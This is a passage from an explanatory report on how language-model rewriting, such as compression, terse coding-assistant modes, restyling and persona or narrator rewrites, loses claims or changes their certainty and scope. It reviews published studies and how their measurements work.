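| GPT-4.1-nano | 3.0 points | Not tested |
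| GPT-4o-mini | 3.4 points | 9.5 points |
| GPT-4o | Not tested | 3.1 points |

Arbuzov and colleagues report that the loss on fine details was three to four times the loss on main points. They tested only GPT-4o-mini on both, and its ratio was 2.8. They also deliberately made the fine-detail questions harder, so the ratio reflects both how easily details are lost and how difficult the answer options were.

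Multiple-choice scores understate how much is missing, because a model that can't find the answer will still guess right about a quarter of the time. If every lost fact leads to a blind guess, then:

> share of facts lost = drop in accuracy ÷ (accuracy on the original − 0.25)

For GPT-4o-mini, this gives an omission rate of about 5 percent for main points and 14 percent for fine details. The true rates could be higher if the model can sometimes work out a missing fact from context.

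Losing a single word in compression can matter. One contract set a deadline of 30 calendar days after written notice, which the compressed version shortened to "DEADLINE=30D-AFTER-NOTICE". The compressed text no longer contained the answer to a question about whether the deadline was in calendar or business days, and a checker that looked only for the number 30 would have missed the error.

### Answers that shrink under a restriction

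Instructions that don't limit length can also remove claims. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found that answers written under trivial restrictions, such as a ban on commas, kept only about half of the claims in unrestricted answers. Telling one model not to open with a phrase such as "Certainly!" cut its average answer from 448 words to 113.

For the claim count, GPT-4o listed 11 to 20 claims in each unrestricted answer and checked whether each appeared in the restricted one. It made 3,355 checks across 192 pairs of answers, accepting paraphrases but counting partly covered claims as missing. Separately, ten people with scientific or technical training rated 960 pairs of answers without knowing which answer had been restricted.

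| Model | Claims found | Length kept | Human rating: coverage | Human rating: correctness | Human rating: readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.4% | 61.0% | −22.5% | −11.2% | −15.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 53.9% | 59.2% | −14.3% | −6.0% | −8.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 38.2% | 26.9% | −41.4% | −21.8% | −31.5% |

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues did not report a resampling baseline, and their results for the ban on bullet points suggest that the omission matters. Mistral's answers without bullet points were slightly longer than its unrestricted answers but contained only 59 percent of the claims in them. On a larger set of questions, a model judge rated Mistral's answers under the ban only 2.8 percent less comprehensive. Mistral had probably replaced many of the missing claims with others of similar value, and it might have done the same if it had answered again without the ban.

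Under the comma ban, 50 percent of Mistral's claims survived. If two unrestricted Mistral answers also shared 59 percent of their claims, the ban would account for only nine points of the 50-point loss.

The human ratings don't have this problem, because the raters judged how much of the topic each answer covered, so an answer lost nothing by replacing one good fact with another. The restricted answers' lower ratings are the best evidence that they had less content. But the raters may also have marked down short answers in general, since ratings of readability and correctness fell too. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues reply that ratings of information fell 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as ratings of style. But their averages for information leave out correctness, and including it lowers the range to 1.3 to 2.0 times.

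The models' answers shrank much less when they wrote freely first and then rewrote the result to meet the restriction. In one example, Qwen explained how vaccines work in 402 words with no restriction, 55 words when it had to avoid "the" from the start, and 323 words when it rewrote its first answer without "the". The rewrite kept the original's seven numbered steps.

This result is promising for restyling, but nobody counted the claims in these rewrites, and a rewriter could replace omitted claims with repetition or new material.

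### Caveman mode

Caveman is a popular 2026 add-on that makes coding assistants reply in clipped fragments to save tokens. Under its rules, listed on skills.sh, a directory of such add-ons, the assistant drops articles, filler, pleasantries and hedging, and leaves code and technical terms unchanged. The rules also state that "all technical substance stay", which implies that hedges have no substance. In their own example, a polite reply that a problem is "likely caused by" something becomes "Bug in auth middleware." This shortens the reply and keeps the diagnosis, but distorts it by stating a probable cause as certain.

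In *Does Speaking to Agents Like Cavemen Really Save 65% of Tokens?*, JetBrains, which makes programming tools, ran Claude Code with and without the add-on. Across 82 pairs of runs, the add-on saved 8.5 percent of output tokens instead of the advertised 65 percent, because most of the output was code and commands that it doesn't change. In *I Tested The Viral Caveman Prompt On 100 Coding Tasks*, Cavaglione (2026) found a 14 percent saving with a different model.

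JetBrains found no clear change in quality. Caveman mode did better on eight tasks, worse on ten and equally well on 64, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 82 percent of the time. But automatic tests graded the finished work, not the assistant's explanations, so an assistant could pass by fixing a bug correctly and still tell the user its cause with unjustified confidence.

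Another developer did grade the text of the replies, comparing caveman mode with other instructions, including a plain "be brief", on 24 prompts. A model judge checked each reply for required facts, required terms and dangerous errors. The replies covered 100 percent of the required facts under every instruction, and "be brief" used about as few tokens as caveman mode.

Every version scored perfectly, so the test was too easy to separate them. With one run per prompt, the test also can't rule out occasional losses. Even if caveman mode dropped a required fact in 12 percent of replies, a set of 24 replies would show no losses about one time in 20.

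The larger problem is that a qualification affects the score only if someone has put it on the list. Tessl's *Compressed caveman-style prose for AI coding agents*, an evaluation page for the add-on, includes a checklist for a question about a programming function that doesn't exist. It awards points for stating that the function doesn't exist and for suggesting a real alternative. These are the main points of a good reply, and a terse model is least likely to drop them.

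Suppose caveman mode shortened the heat-pump answer to this:

> Heat pumps lower office running costs. In a trial, 40 offices replaced their gas boilers with heat pumps, and heating bills fell by an average of 18 percent in the first year. Maintenance cost the same. Poorly insulated buildings saved less. No building in the trial was over 2,000 square metres, the winter was mild, and electricity has become more expensive since.

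A checklist might require the recommendation, the trial, the 18 percent saving and the insulation caveat. This version includes all four and scores 100 percent, but its claim retention under the strict matching rule is only 4/8. It drops "probably" from the conclusion and "roughly" from the saving, gives maintenance costs as the same instead of about the same, and no longer describes the winter as unusually mild. A fairer checklist would list each qualification separately, and the evaluator would write it from the original before seeing the rewrite.

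In *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026), models answered short factual and mathematical questions in full sentences and again in a telegraphic style without articles, prepositions or modal verbs such as "may". The two versions had to be completely equivalent, meaning that each entailed the other. Among six models that don't specialise in reasoning, 51.9 percent of the telegraphic answers were correct but failed this test.

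That figure is not a rate of lost claims, because an answer that leaves out one minor step fails the test just like one that leaves out every step. Adeyemi and colleagues describe the result as a difference in text, not in content, and they didn't measure how much the answers would have differed under two ordinary instructions. When they cut the full answers to the length of the telegraphic ones, the figure rose to 80.4 percent, which they take as evidence that length was not the cause. But shortening an answer this way can remove its conclusion, and then the two versions can't match even if the telegraphic one has lost nothing important.

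## Restyling: measuring changes in how certain a claim sounds

A restyled answer can keep every topic word of the original and still change its claims, because the small words around the topic affect how strong a claim is. The confident version of the heat-pump answer covers the same trial, bills and buildings as the original, but its first sentence replaces "would probably" with "will". Checks on numbers, names and overall similarity can easily miss such changes, so some researchers measure expressed certainty directly.

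### Where a claim gets its strength

Four kinds of wording matter most.

| Wording | Weaker | Stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | A heat pump would probably lower costs | A heat pump will lower costs |
| Reporting verb | The trial suggests that heat pumps lower bills | The trial proves that heat pumps lower bills |
| Quantifier | Most offices in the trial saved money | Every office in the trial saved money |
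| Attribution | According to the manufacturer, maintenance costs the same | Maintenance costs the same |

Changing a reporting verb can make a claim sound more certain even when the original has no hedge to remove, and the change is easy to overlook. In an example from Belem and colleagues, three in four participants "perceived" that alcohol advertisements broke the advertising code. Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased this to say that participants "identified" the advertisements as breaking it. "Identified" implies that the advertisements did break the code, which "perceived" leaves open.

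The simplest measure is to count hedges. *SciZoom* (2026) counted words such as "may", "likely" and "suggest" in machine-learning abstracts and found that their frequency fell 22.8 percent after language models arrived, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. The drop is consistent with models removing hedges, but the count can't show which abstracts a model had edited.

Hedge counts are also hard to interpret. *The Cost of Perfect English* (2026) examined how polishing by language models changed the writing of second-language students. Gemini 1.5 halved the frequency of hedges, from 7.97 to 3.98, but it also cut boosters, which are words such as "clearly" that strengthen a claim. DeepSeek v3.2 raised hedge frequency slightly, to 8.68. A text that loses both hedges and boosters may sound more certain, less certain or about the same, and the totals don't show which claims changed.

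An evaluator can learn more by rating claims on a fixed scale. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared research papers with the press releases and news stories about them. When a paper had found only that two things tend to occur together, which doesn't show that one causes the other, they rated each text's main claim on a seven-point scale. The bottom two levels are for texts that don't mention a relation or that deny one. The other five are illustrated, in ascending order, by the claims that wine is "associated with" cancer, is "linked to" it, "might increase" the risk, "can increase" it and "increases" it. A text that moves up the scale makes a stronger claim, whichever words changed. But the scale covers only causal claims, so it wouldn't help with a sentence about maintenance costs.

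### Comparing certainty in pairs

Belem and colleagues wanted a measure that works for any kind of claim. They assume that each text has some level of expressed certainty *c* between 0 and 1, and define the change as:

> δ = *c*(rewrite) − *c*(original)
>
> certainty distortion = share of rewrites for which δ is not zero

Upward distortion is the share of rewrites with δ above zero, and downward distortion is the share with δ below zero. The two add up to the total.

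Nobody can observe *c* directly. Earlier researchers trained small models to score one text at a time, but the scores bunch near the top of the scale. When an edit changed "suggested" to "strongly support" in a finding about a disease, one model's score rose only from 0.997 to 0.999.

Belem and colleagues estimate the direction of the change by comparing the two texts. A model judge, GPT-5.4 mini, receives them as text A and text B, with no sign of which is the original. It reasons about the wording of each and picks one of five answers, from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with "No Clear Difference" in the middle. The judge then repeats the comparison with the texts in reverse order, because models sometimes favour a text for its position. If the judge favours the same text both times but with different strength, the weaker answer counts. If it favours different texts, the pair counts as a tie.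 For the rewrites of scientific findings, the two orders gave conflicting answers in 7 to 18 percent of pairs, depending on the model and the task.

To validate the judge, Belem and colleagues recruited 138 people and kept the 129 who passed their quality checks. Each person compared 20 pairs from a pool of 240. The participants agreed poorly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers also compared each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's. The rank correlation was 0.34 for the average person and 0.47 for the judge. The judge therefore predicts a group's opinion better than a typical reader does, though it still often differs from the group on a particular pair.

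Poor agreement may partly result from asking people a loose question. Sumner and colleagues' trained coders followed a detailed protocol with fixed levels, and their average kappa, a similar measure of agreement, was 0.88. Belem and colleagues asked members of the public which of two texts sounded more confident. A fixed scale gives more reliable ratings but misses any change its designers didn't anticipate.

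The judge can also find differences where there are none. In an early test with simpler instructions, it compared 100 findings with model-written versions that were meant to be equally certain. It rated nine of the versions as more certain and four as less certain. Some of those 13 may have differed, since the researchers also found it hard to agree on such pairs. When the findings were deliberately changed, the judge detected 99 of 100 weakened versions and 91 of 100 strengthened ones. Belem and colleagues don't subtract a background rate of false detections from their results, so a distortion rate in the low teens could be mostly noise.

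### How often models change certainty

The main experiment used 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, all written by people. Half of the X-ray sentences came from a group chosen for uncertain wording. Five models paraphrased each sentence. They also rewrote the findings in the style of a *New York Times* journalist and the X-ray sentences in simpler language. The table gives the share of rewrites with any change in certainty.

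| Model | Science: paraphrase | Science: news style | X-ray: paraphrase | X-ray: simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

News style had the highest rates for every model. In one original text, studies "provide evidence" that growth factors can make amputation wounds regenerate. GPT-5.4 nano kept that phrase in its news version, but the other four models wrote that scientists or researchers had "discovered" or "found" the effect.

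The low rates for simplified X-ray sentences may not mean that plain language is a safe style, because the simplification prompt, unlike the others, told the models to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretations. Belem and colleagues also suggest that models have been trained on many confident statements of general scientific claims but have no information about a particular patient's lungs, so they have less familiar wording to reuse.

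The rates also depend heavily on how large a change must be to count. Belem and colleagues repeated the news-style measurement with a stricter threshold and, separately, with one of the older models that score a single text.

| Measure for news-style rewrites | Lowest of the five models | Highest of the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Any change, according to the judge | 44.3% | 75.3% |
| Any change, according to the older scoring model | 28.7% | 41.8% |
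| Only changes the judge called clear | 4.3% | 15.6% |

So most of the changes behind the highest figures were slight. The older scoring model is bad at detecting strengthened claims, so it probably misses many real changes. Its results still showed more distortion in news style than in paraphrases, and more for science than for X-ray reports.

Rates were lower again for longer texts, which are closer to a chatbot's answer. When the same models paraphrased or summarised whole abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15.0 to 24.8 percent of the claims that appeared in both versions. For the findings sections of X-ray reports, they changed the certainty of 2.0 to 5.0 percent of sentences. The drop for X-ray reports is partly expected, because most sentences in a full report are observations with no hedge. The judge also had to match up the claims before comparing them, and Belem and colleagues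 have not yet tested this version against human ratings.

### More certain or less certain

Most of the five models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 raised and lowered it about equally often on the scientific findings, and Llama lowered it more often than it raised it on the X-ray sentences.

Belem and colleagues checked whether this imbalance could arise simply because hedged sentences have more room to rise in certainty than confident ones have to fall. They ranked the findings by certainty and compared the bottom quarter with the top quarter. All the models except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50 to 75 percent of the least certain findings, but lowered that of only 20 to 50 percent of the most certain ones. The two groups were the same size, so a lack of room doesn't explain the gap. Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite also raised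 the certainty of about a fifth of the most certain findings. In one paraphrase, "We show" became "Our analysis proves".

A paraphrase can also mislead by making a claim sound weaker. In one example, advice to work up to exercise sessions of at least 20 minutes on most days changed from "is recommended" to "It is suggested", which makes established advice sound more optional.

Larger models didn't consistently do better. Belem and colleagues tested more models from three families on news-style rewriting. The table splits their results by direction.

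| Model | Raised certainty | Lowered certainty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% |

The total for the GPT family hardly changed with model size (44.3 percent for the smallest model and 46.1 percent for the largest), but the direction of the changes in certainty did. The full GPT-5.4 made findings sound less certain twice as often as more certain. The bias toward making findings sound more certain shrank with model size in the Claude family and grew in the Gemini family. Overconfident rewriting is therefore common but not universal, and an evaluator shouldn't assume that a new model has the same bias as an older one.

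Shortening partly explains why rewrites tend to sound more certain, because hedges are easy to cut. Belem and colleagues found that shorter rewrites were more likely to raise certainty. But several models still raised it in roughly 45 to 55 percent of news-style rewrites that were within one word of the original's length.

Random sampling doesn't explain the tilt toward stronger claims either. Models normally sample each token according to its probability. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, increased distortion by 9 to 20 percent, and most of the additional changes made claims stronger, so the stronger wording is often the most probable one.

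### The human precedent

People also change certainty when they rewrite science for a wider audience. Belem and colleagues' judge found distortion in 23.9 percent of the news sentences that journalists had written about the same 397 findings, compared with 44.3 to 75.3 percent for the models.

The researchers caution that this is not a controlled comparison, because the journalists had different context, goals and conventions. The choice of sentences may also have favored the journalists, because the researchers kept a finding only if people had rated its news version as a close match in content, which would have removed the loosest human rewrites. Nobody filtered the models' rewrites this way. The figures therefore can't show that models distort certainty two or three times as often as journalists do.

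Sumner and colleagues found that exaggeration was common before anyone used chatbots. They examined 462 press releases on health research issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, along with 668 related news stories. Thirty-three percent of the releases on correlational research made a stronger causal claim than the paper did. Where the release, the paper or a related news story offered advice, 40 percent of releases gave more direct advice than the paper. Thirty-six percent of the releases on research in animals, cells or simulations went further than the paper in applying the results to humans.

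News stories were often exaggerated too, but much of the exaggeration was already in the press release. When a release overstated a causal claim, 81 percent of the stories did too, compared with 18 percent when it didn't. A rewriter who works from a strengthened version can pass on the error without adding one. Belem and colleagues found that certainty kept rising when models paraphrased their own versions of X-ray sentences.

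How often people overstate claims may also change. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, a follow-up study, found overstated causal claims in 28 percent of press releases in 2014 and 13 percent in 2015, after the first study received wide publicity. The estimates' margins of error overlap, and the fall may have had other causes.

### Wider claims that keep their hedges

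A rewrite can also strengthen a claim by applying it to more people, places or times. The original heat-pump answer in the previous section was only about "your office", but the clipped version began "Heat pumps lower office running costs". The new sentence is a generic, a statement about a whole category without a limiting word such as "some" or "most".

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, examined 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of abstracts and articles from leading scientific and medical journals. They looked for three kinds of broadening: generics; changes from past to present tense, which make a result from one sample sound generally true; and changes from description to recommendation.

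In one original text, two specific weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group and omitted the doses, the time limit and the comparison with a placebo.

Four models summarized 100 medical abstracts. The table gives the share of summaries that introduced a broader kind of conclusion than the abstract contained. The second column gives the results when the prompt told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

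| Model | Simple request | Accuracy request |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

Changes in the opposite direction occurred at most 4 percent of the time for any of these models under either prompt, so when the models' summaries erred, they nearly always claimed too much.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models with experts who summarise medical articles for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the three models they tested as for the experts. The experts' summaries didn't differ significantly from the articles. But these experts are specialists writing for other specialists, and a university press office might do much worse.

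The study's definition of broadening is strict. One abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with fewer cancers among adults with obesity. DeepSeek's summary changed this to "is associated" but kept the same group, and the study counted the change as an error. The two claims do differ, since an association can hold in one study and not in general, but many readers would accept the summary. A single broad conclusion was also enough for a whole summary to count as broad, so longer summaries had more chances to fail. The percentages are therefore shares of summaries, not of claims, and shouldn't be compared directly with those of Belem and colleagues.

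The broader claims often kept hedges such as "may" and "suggests". For example, "Heat pumps may lower office running costs" is hedged, but it is still about offices in general. An evaluator therefore has to check a claim's scope separately from its certainty.

### Asking a model to keep the certainty

Belem and colleagues tried to reduce distortion by adding instructions to their prompts for the scientific findings. These told the model to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text." With all three instructions, average distortion fell from 50.6 to 40.1 percent for paraphrases and from 64.3 to 41.9 percent for news style.

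The last instruction also removed most of the upward tilt. Before the change, paraphrases raised certainty in 26.7 percent of cases and lowered it in 23.9 percent. Afterwards, they raised it in 19.4 percent and lowered it in 20.7 percent. This near balance makes the improvement look larger than it is, because two in five findings still had the wrong strength.

If a rewriter turns "may" into "will" in five claims and "will" into "may" in five others, the average of δ can be zero even though all ten claims have changed. A reader who relies on one of those claims isn't helped by an opposite error in another, so an evaluator should report upward and downward distortion separately.

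Cautious prompts also helped in *Possible or Definite?* (2026), a benchmark of how well models preserve diagnostic uncertainty in clinical text. Three models wrote summaries for clinicians taking over a patient's care, first with a basic prompt and then with a "guarded" one.

| Model | Findings retained: basic → guarded | Retained findings with the same uncertainty: basic → guarded |
|---|---|---|
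| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55.3% → 67.8% | 43.3% → 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0% → 62.5% | 45.6% → 62.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 53.4% → 59.2% | 44.4% → 56.2% |

Multiplying the two shares gives the proportion of findings that reached the summary with their uncertainty intact, which was 23 to 24 percent with the basic prompt and 33 to 42 percent with the guarded one. Patient-friendly rewrites did worse than summaries on both measures. When the models changed a finding's uncertainty, they almost always made the finding definite. The benchmark tracks uncertain findings, which can gain more certainty than they can lose, so it can't show whether the models would also weaken confident ones.

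In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, by contrast, asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, although it seemed to help Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They compare this to people thinking of a pink elephant when they try not to, but they haven't tested that explanation. A simpler possibility is that the request produced longer summaries with more conclusions, which their analysis can't rule out because it didn't adjust for length.

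The results of the two studies also differ on randomness. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76 percent lower at a temperature of 0, where the model's choices are the least random, than at 0.7, and they recommend using 0 for important work. Belem and colleagues found more distortion at the least random setting. Both results could be right, because Peters and Chin-Yee measured the scope of conclusions in summaries, while Belem and colleagues measured the certainty of single sentences. Neither a low temperature nor a general request for accuracy is a dependable safeguard, and users have to test any remedy on the model and kind of text involved.

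### Possible causes

The models' stated views of the scientific findings don't explain the pattern. Belem and colleagues tested whether models strengthen claims they support and weaken those they oppose. They asked the models whether they supported or opposed each finding, and how firmly. The correlation between the answers and the changes in the rewrites was about −0.1.

They propose two other causes. Models may learn a genre's habits during training and apply them whatever the original contains. Science journalism favours confident statements, while radiologists have established ways of expressing doubt. This would help explain why news style had the highest rates, but not why rates were also high for plain paraphrases of scientific findings.

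The other possibility is the later stage of training, in which developers adjust a model using people's ratings of its answers. Earlier research on question answering found that people give lower ratings to answers that express uncertainty, and that models tend more towards stronger wording after this stage. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect the same cause. They note that a preview version of ChatGPT-4.5 broadened conclusions less than most of the other new models they tested. This is weak evidence, because ChatGPT-4.5 differed from the others in many ways. Neither team gave the same rewriting task to a model before and after this stage, which would be a better test.

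### Does a hedge belong to the claim?

All these rates are based on the assumption that changing a hedge changes the claim, but some researchers disagree. In their annotation guide, for example, Wu and colleagues accept replacing "consistently outperforms" with "arguably outperforms" as only a shift in tone. Belem and colleagues would count the same change as distortion if their judge found one version more certain.

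The case for the guide's view is that a word such as "arguably" or "probably" describes the writer's confidence, not the thing the sentence is about. A fact-checker can use a table of results to check whether one method beat another, but not how sure the author was, so the hedge doesn't affect the check.

Dropping a hedge can change what readers do, because most of them never see the evidence and rely on the stated confidence. A doctor who reads that pneumonia is possible may order another test, while one who reads that it is present may start treatment. Dropping a hedge also fails the test of sameness described earlier, because it rules out situations that the original allowed.

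Both sides count changes of quantity as drift, since the guide treats an added "approximately" as a change of fact. They disagree only about words that express confidence. The guide's example, "consistently", illustrates that disagreement poorly because it is closer to a quantifier.

Other results from Wu and colleagues suggest that hedging also affects fact-checking models. They had 11 models check scientific claims against tables and figures, before and after another model rewrote the claims in a more cautious tone. The checkers became more likely to accept the cautious versions, by 2 to 6 percentage points when the evidence supported the original claim and by 2 to 9 points when it refuted it. Correcting the claims' grammar had little effect. A weaker claim is compatible with more evidence, so a good checker should accept it more readily. But the checkers may also have responded to the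 tone alone, and the experiment can't fully separate the two explanations.

People also disagreed about whether the cautious rewrites changed the meaning. Wu and colleagues showed annotators a sample of these rewrites, excluding those that a filter had flagged for adding a hedge just before a number or comparison. The annotators found the meaning unchanged in 78.1 percent of their judgments, even though their guide told them to disregard tone.

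An evaluator can avoid settling the dispute by recording separately whether each statement was kept and whether its strength changed. The confident heat-pump answer keeps all eight of the original's statements but strengthens one. Its claim retention is 8/8 if "probably" counts as tone and 7/8 if it counts as part of the claim. Reporting "eight statements kept, one of them strengthened" is correct on both views and directs the reader to the sentence that changed.

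## Personas and narrators: when a change of voice changes the facts

Unlike a rewrite in plain or confident language, a rewrite with a persona has a particular speaker, with a point of view and limits on what they could know. The model may also invent experiences for that speaker. The career it invented for the cheerful heating engineer is easy to spot, but changes to the facts can be less obvious when the speaker took part in the events.

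Suppose an instruction asks for the heat-pump answer in the voice of a manager whose office was in the trial:

> My office swapped its gas boiler for a heat pump as part of a trial. Our heating bill fell by roughly 18 percent in the first year, and maintenance cost us about the same as before. The winter was unusually mild, though, and electricity has since become more expensive. A heat pump would probably lower your office's running costs too.

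The original gave 18 percent as an average over 40 offices, but the rewrite applies it to one office's bill. The manager has no obvious way of knowing how the other 39 offices did, so the rewrite omits the trial's size, the insulation caveat and the limit on building size. Under the strict matching rule, it keeps only three of the eight claims: the conclusion, the mild winter and the price of electricity. The rewriter could have kept the rest by having the manager quote the trial's report, but a request for a personal account makes that less likely.

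### Complaints in 36 voices

The consumer complaints that Priest studied are a simpler case, because the speaker was always the bank's customer. The rewrites changed only the customer's apparent age (young or old), home (urban, suburban or rural), education (high school or college) and socioeconomic status (low, middle or high), giving 36 combinations. GPT-4o-mini wrote the rewrites that Priest audited, and it was instructed to keep every fact.

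Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2 each compared 1,440 rewrites of 40 complaints with the originals. They listed every factual difference and called it material if a careful complaints handler could reasonably make a different decision because of it. The results below are weighted to represent complaints in general.

| Who found a material change | Share of rewrites |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
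| GPT-5.2 | 11.7% |
| At least one of them | 13.2% |
| Both | 1.8% |

An exact check found different dollar amounts in 0.3 percent of rewrites and different years in 1.0 percent, so checking numbers alone would have missed most of what the auditors flagged.

These rates probably understate total factual drift, because a change can distort a claim without affecting the remedy. They are also imprecise, since all the rewrites came from only 40 complaints. The 95 percent confidence intervals are 1.1 to 6.6 percent for Claude and 6.2 to 17.8 percent for GPT-5.2.

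To test the auditors, Priest planted known changes in other complaints. Some edits added a documented bank error that had cost the customer money, and others made the problem the customer's own fault. Claude rated 99 percent of these edits as material, and GPT-5.2 rated 98 percent. But the edits reversed or transformed the whole complaint, so the high scores don't mean that an auditor would notice a smaller change, such as a missing "I think".

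The choice of voice made little difference. Before weighting, at least one auditor flagged 19.3 percent of the rewrites in an older person's voice and 16.2 percent of those in a younger person's, and the gaps for education and status were similar or smaller. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote complaints in a plain, neutral style, at least one auditor flagged only 6.5 percent. That prompt also told the model to keep the strength and certainty of every claim, which the persona prompt did not state explicitly, so the lower rate may be due to that instruction rather than the plain style.

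Priest mainly examined whether a complaint's voice affects its outcome. When the same audited complaint was written in two voices, GPT-4o-mini made different compensation decisions in 5.0 percent of pairs. Excluding rewrites that failed the fact check lowered this only to 4.7 percent. Most of the inconsistency therefore came from the wording or from factual changes that neither auditor caught.

### Why 84.5 percent agreement can be weak

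The two auditors gave the same verdict on 84.5 percent of the persona rewrites, but their kappa was only 0.16. Kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement that would arise by chance if each auditor flagged texts at its usual rate but picked them at random:

> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The weighted rates are enough to work out an example.

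| | GPT-5.2 flags it | GPT-5.2 passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude flags it | 1.8% | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| Claude passes it | 9.9% | 86.8% | 96.7% |
| Total | 11.7% | 88.3% | 100% |

The auditors agree on 1.8 + 86.8 = 88.6 percent of rewrites. If they picked at random, both would flag 0.033 × 0.117, or 0.4 percent, and both would pass 0.967 × 0.883, or 85.4 percent. Chance agreement is therefore 85.8 percent, and:

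> kappa = (0.886 − 0.858) ÷ (1 − 0.858) = 0.20

Claude and GPT-5.2 would agree about 86 percent of the time by chance, because both usually answer that nothing material has changed. Their actual agreement was less than three percentage points higher. A more direct sign of trouble is that Claude flagged only 15 percent of the rewrites that GPT-5.2 flagged.

The result is 0.20 rather than the published 0.16 because the published agreement and kappa are unweighted. Priest deliberately took half of the 40 complaints from those where the voice had changed GPT-4o-mini's compensation decision, although such complaints made up only about 15 percent of a larger sample. In the unweighted data, at least one auditor flagged about 18 percent of rewrites instead of 13.2 percent, so there were more rewrites on which the auditors could disagree.

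Kappa also depends on which texts it is calculated on. It was 0.46 over all 1,690 pairs in the audit, including the planted edits. An auditor's agreement with others on obvious changes is therefore a poor guide to its agreement on ordinary rewrites.

Priest warns against treating 1.8 and 13.2 percent as the lowest and highest possible rates of material change, because both auditors could flag the same harmless difference or miss the same real one. Only a careful check by people could narrow the range, and the study did not include one.

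### More persona, less of the original

Even if a short description of a speaker changes few facts, a detailed one might change more. Doan and colleagues tested this on 800 user messages by keeping the persona the same and varying how much of it the rewriting model saw. PersonaHub and SynthPAI are earlier formats for describing personas.

| Persona description | Length in words | Rewrites that adopted the style | Rewrites that kept the intent |
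|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| PersonaHub format | 13 | 5.5% | 99.8% |
| SynthPAI format | 83 | 43.5% | 98.0% |
| PersonaFactory format | 280 | 69.2% | 96.1% |

The 13-word description hardly changed the style, so it had little chance to change anything else. The 280-word profile changed the style far more and lowered the intent score by about four points, but almost all of that drop came from messages that the model also translated into another language. A detailed persona did little harm by this measure when the message stayed in the same language.

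But the measure is lenient about added details. The rate of preserved intent, by the same kind of check, was 96.6 percent across the whole collection, which includes real and synthetic user messages. The strict check described earlier, which about three in four messages passed, better indicates how much the rewriting changed.

Even the strict check tests only whether the request stayed the same, not whether the facts did. One rewritten message gained a sarcastic aside about parks that feel as if an education bureaucrat had approved them. An outside judge labelled it "same request" all three times, reasonably, because the user still wants the same thing. A comparison of claims might count the aside as an addition. Similarly, a persona rewrite of an answer can keep the recommendation but change the reasons for it.

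### News retold by a narrator

A model has more freedom when it tells a story through a narrator than when it only changes how a complainant speaks. In *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026) had three small commercial models rewrite 2,000 news articles as summaries and as stories. Each story had one of 12 narrators, such as a victim, a perpetrator, a neighbour, a journalist or a neutral observer. The models declined to write 74 of the stories, which left 1,926. The collection is called ReTold-2k.

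For each text, the two models that hadn't written it checked it for six types of distortion. The table gives the share of texts with a distortion that the narrator's viewpoint did not justify, averaged over the three judges. The examples are the researchers' own, and some are shortened.

| Type | Example or definition | Summaries | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing Actor | "The army burned the village" becomes "the village burned" | 1.4% | 8.3% |
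| Role Reversal | The perpetrator takes the victim's place | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Causal Fading | Deaths from shelling become shelling and, separately, deaths | 2.4% | 16.9% |
| Claim Laundering | "Police said" disappears and the claim becomes plain fact | 44.9% | 34.0% |
| Selective Omission | Important content is missing beyond what the length requires | 43.7% | 32.9% |
| Invented Addition | The text contains facts or evaluations that the article lacks | 41.7% | 54.6% |

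Lost attributions, omissions and additions were common in both summaries and stories. The first three types in the table, which Park and colleagues call accountability distortions, alter who did what to whom or why. Role Reversal appeared only in stories, and the other two were rare in summaries but six to seven times as common in stories.

The judges differed greatly in strictness, so the averages are rough. The standard deviation for Invented Addition in summaries was 31.7 points, nearly as large as the rate itself. Two judges agreed on an accountability distortion in 6.4 percent of stories and 0.4 percent of summaries. The difference between stories and summaries is convincing, though the exact rates are uncertain.

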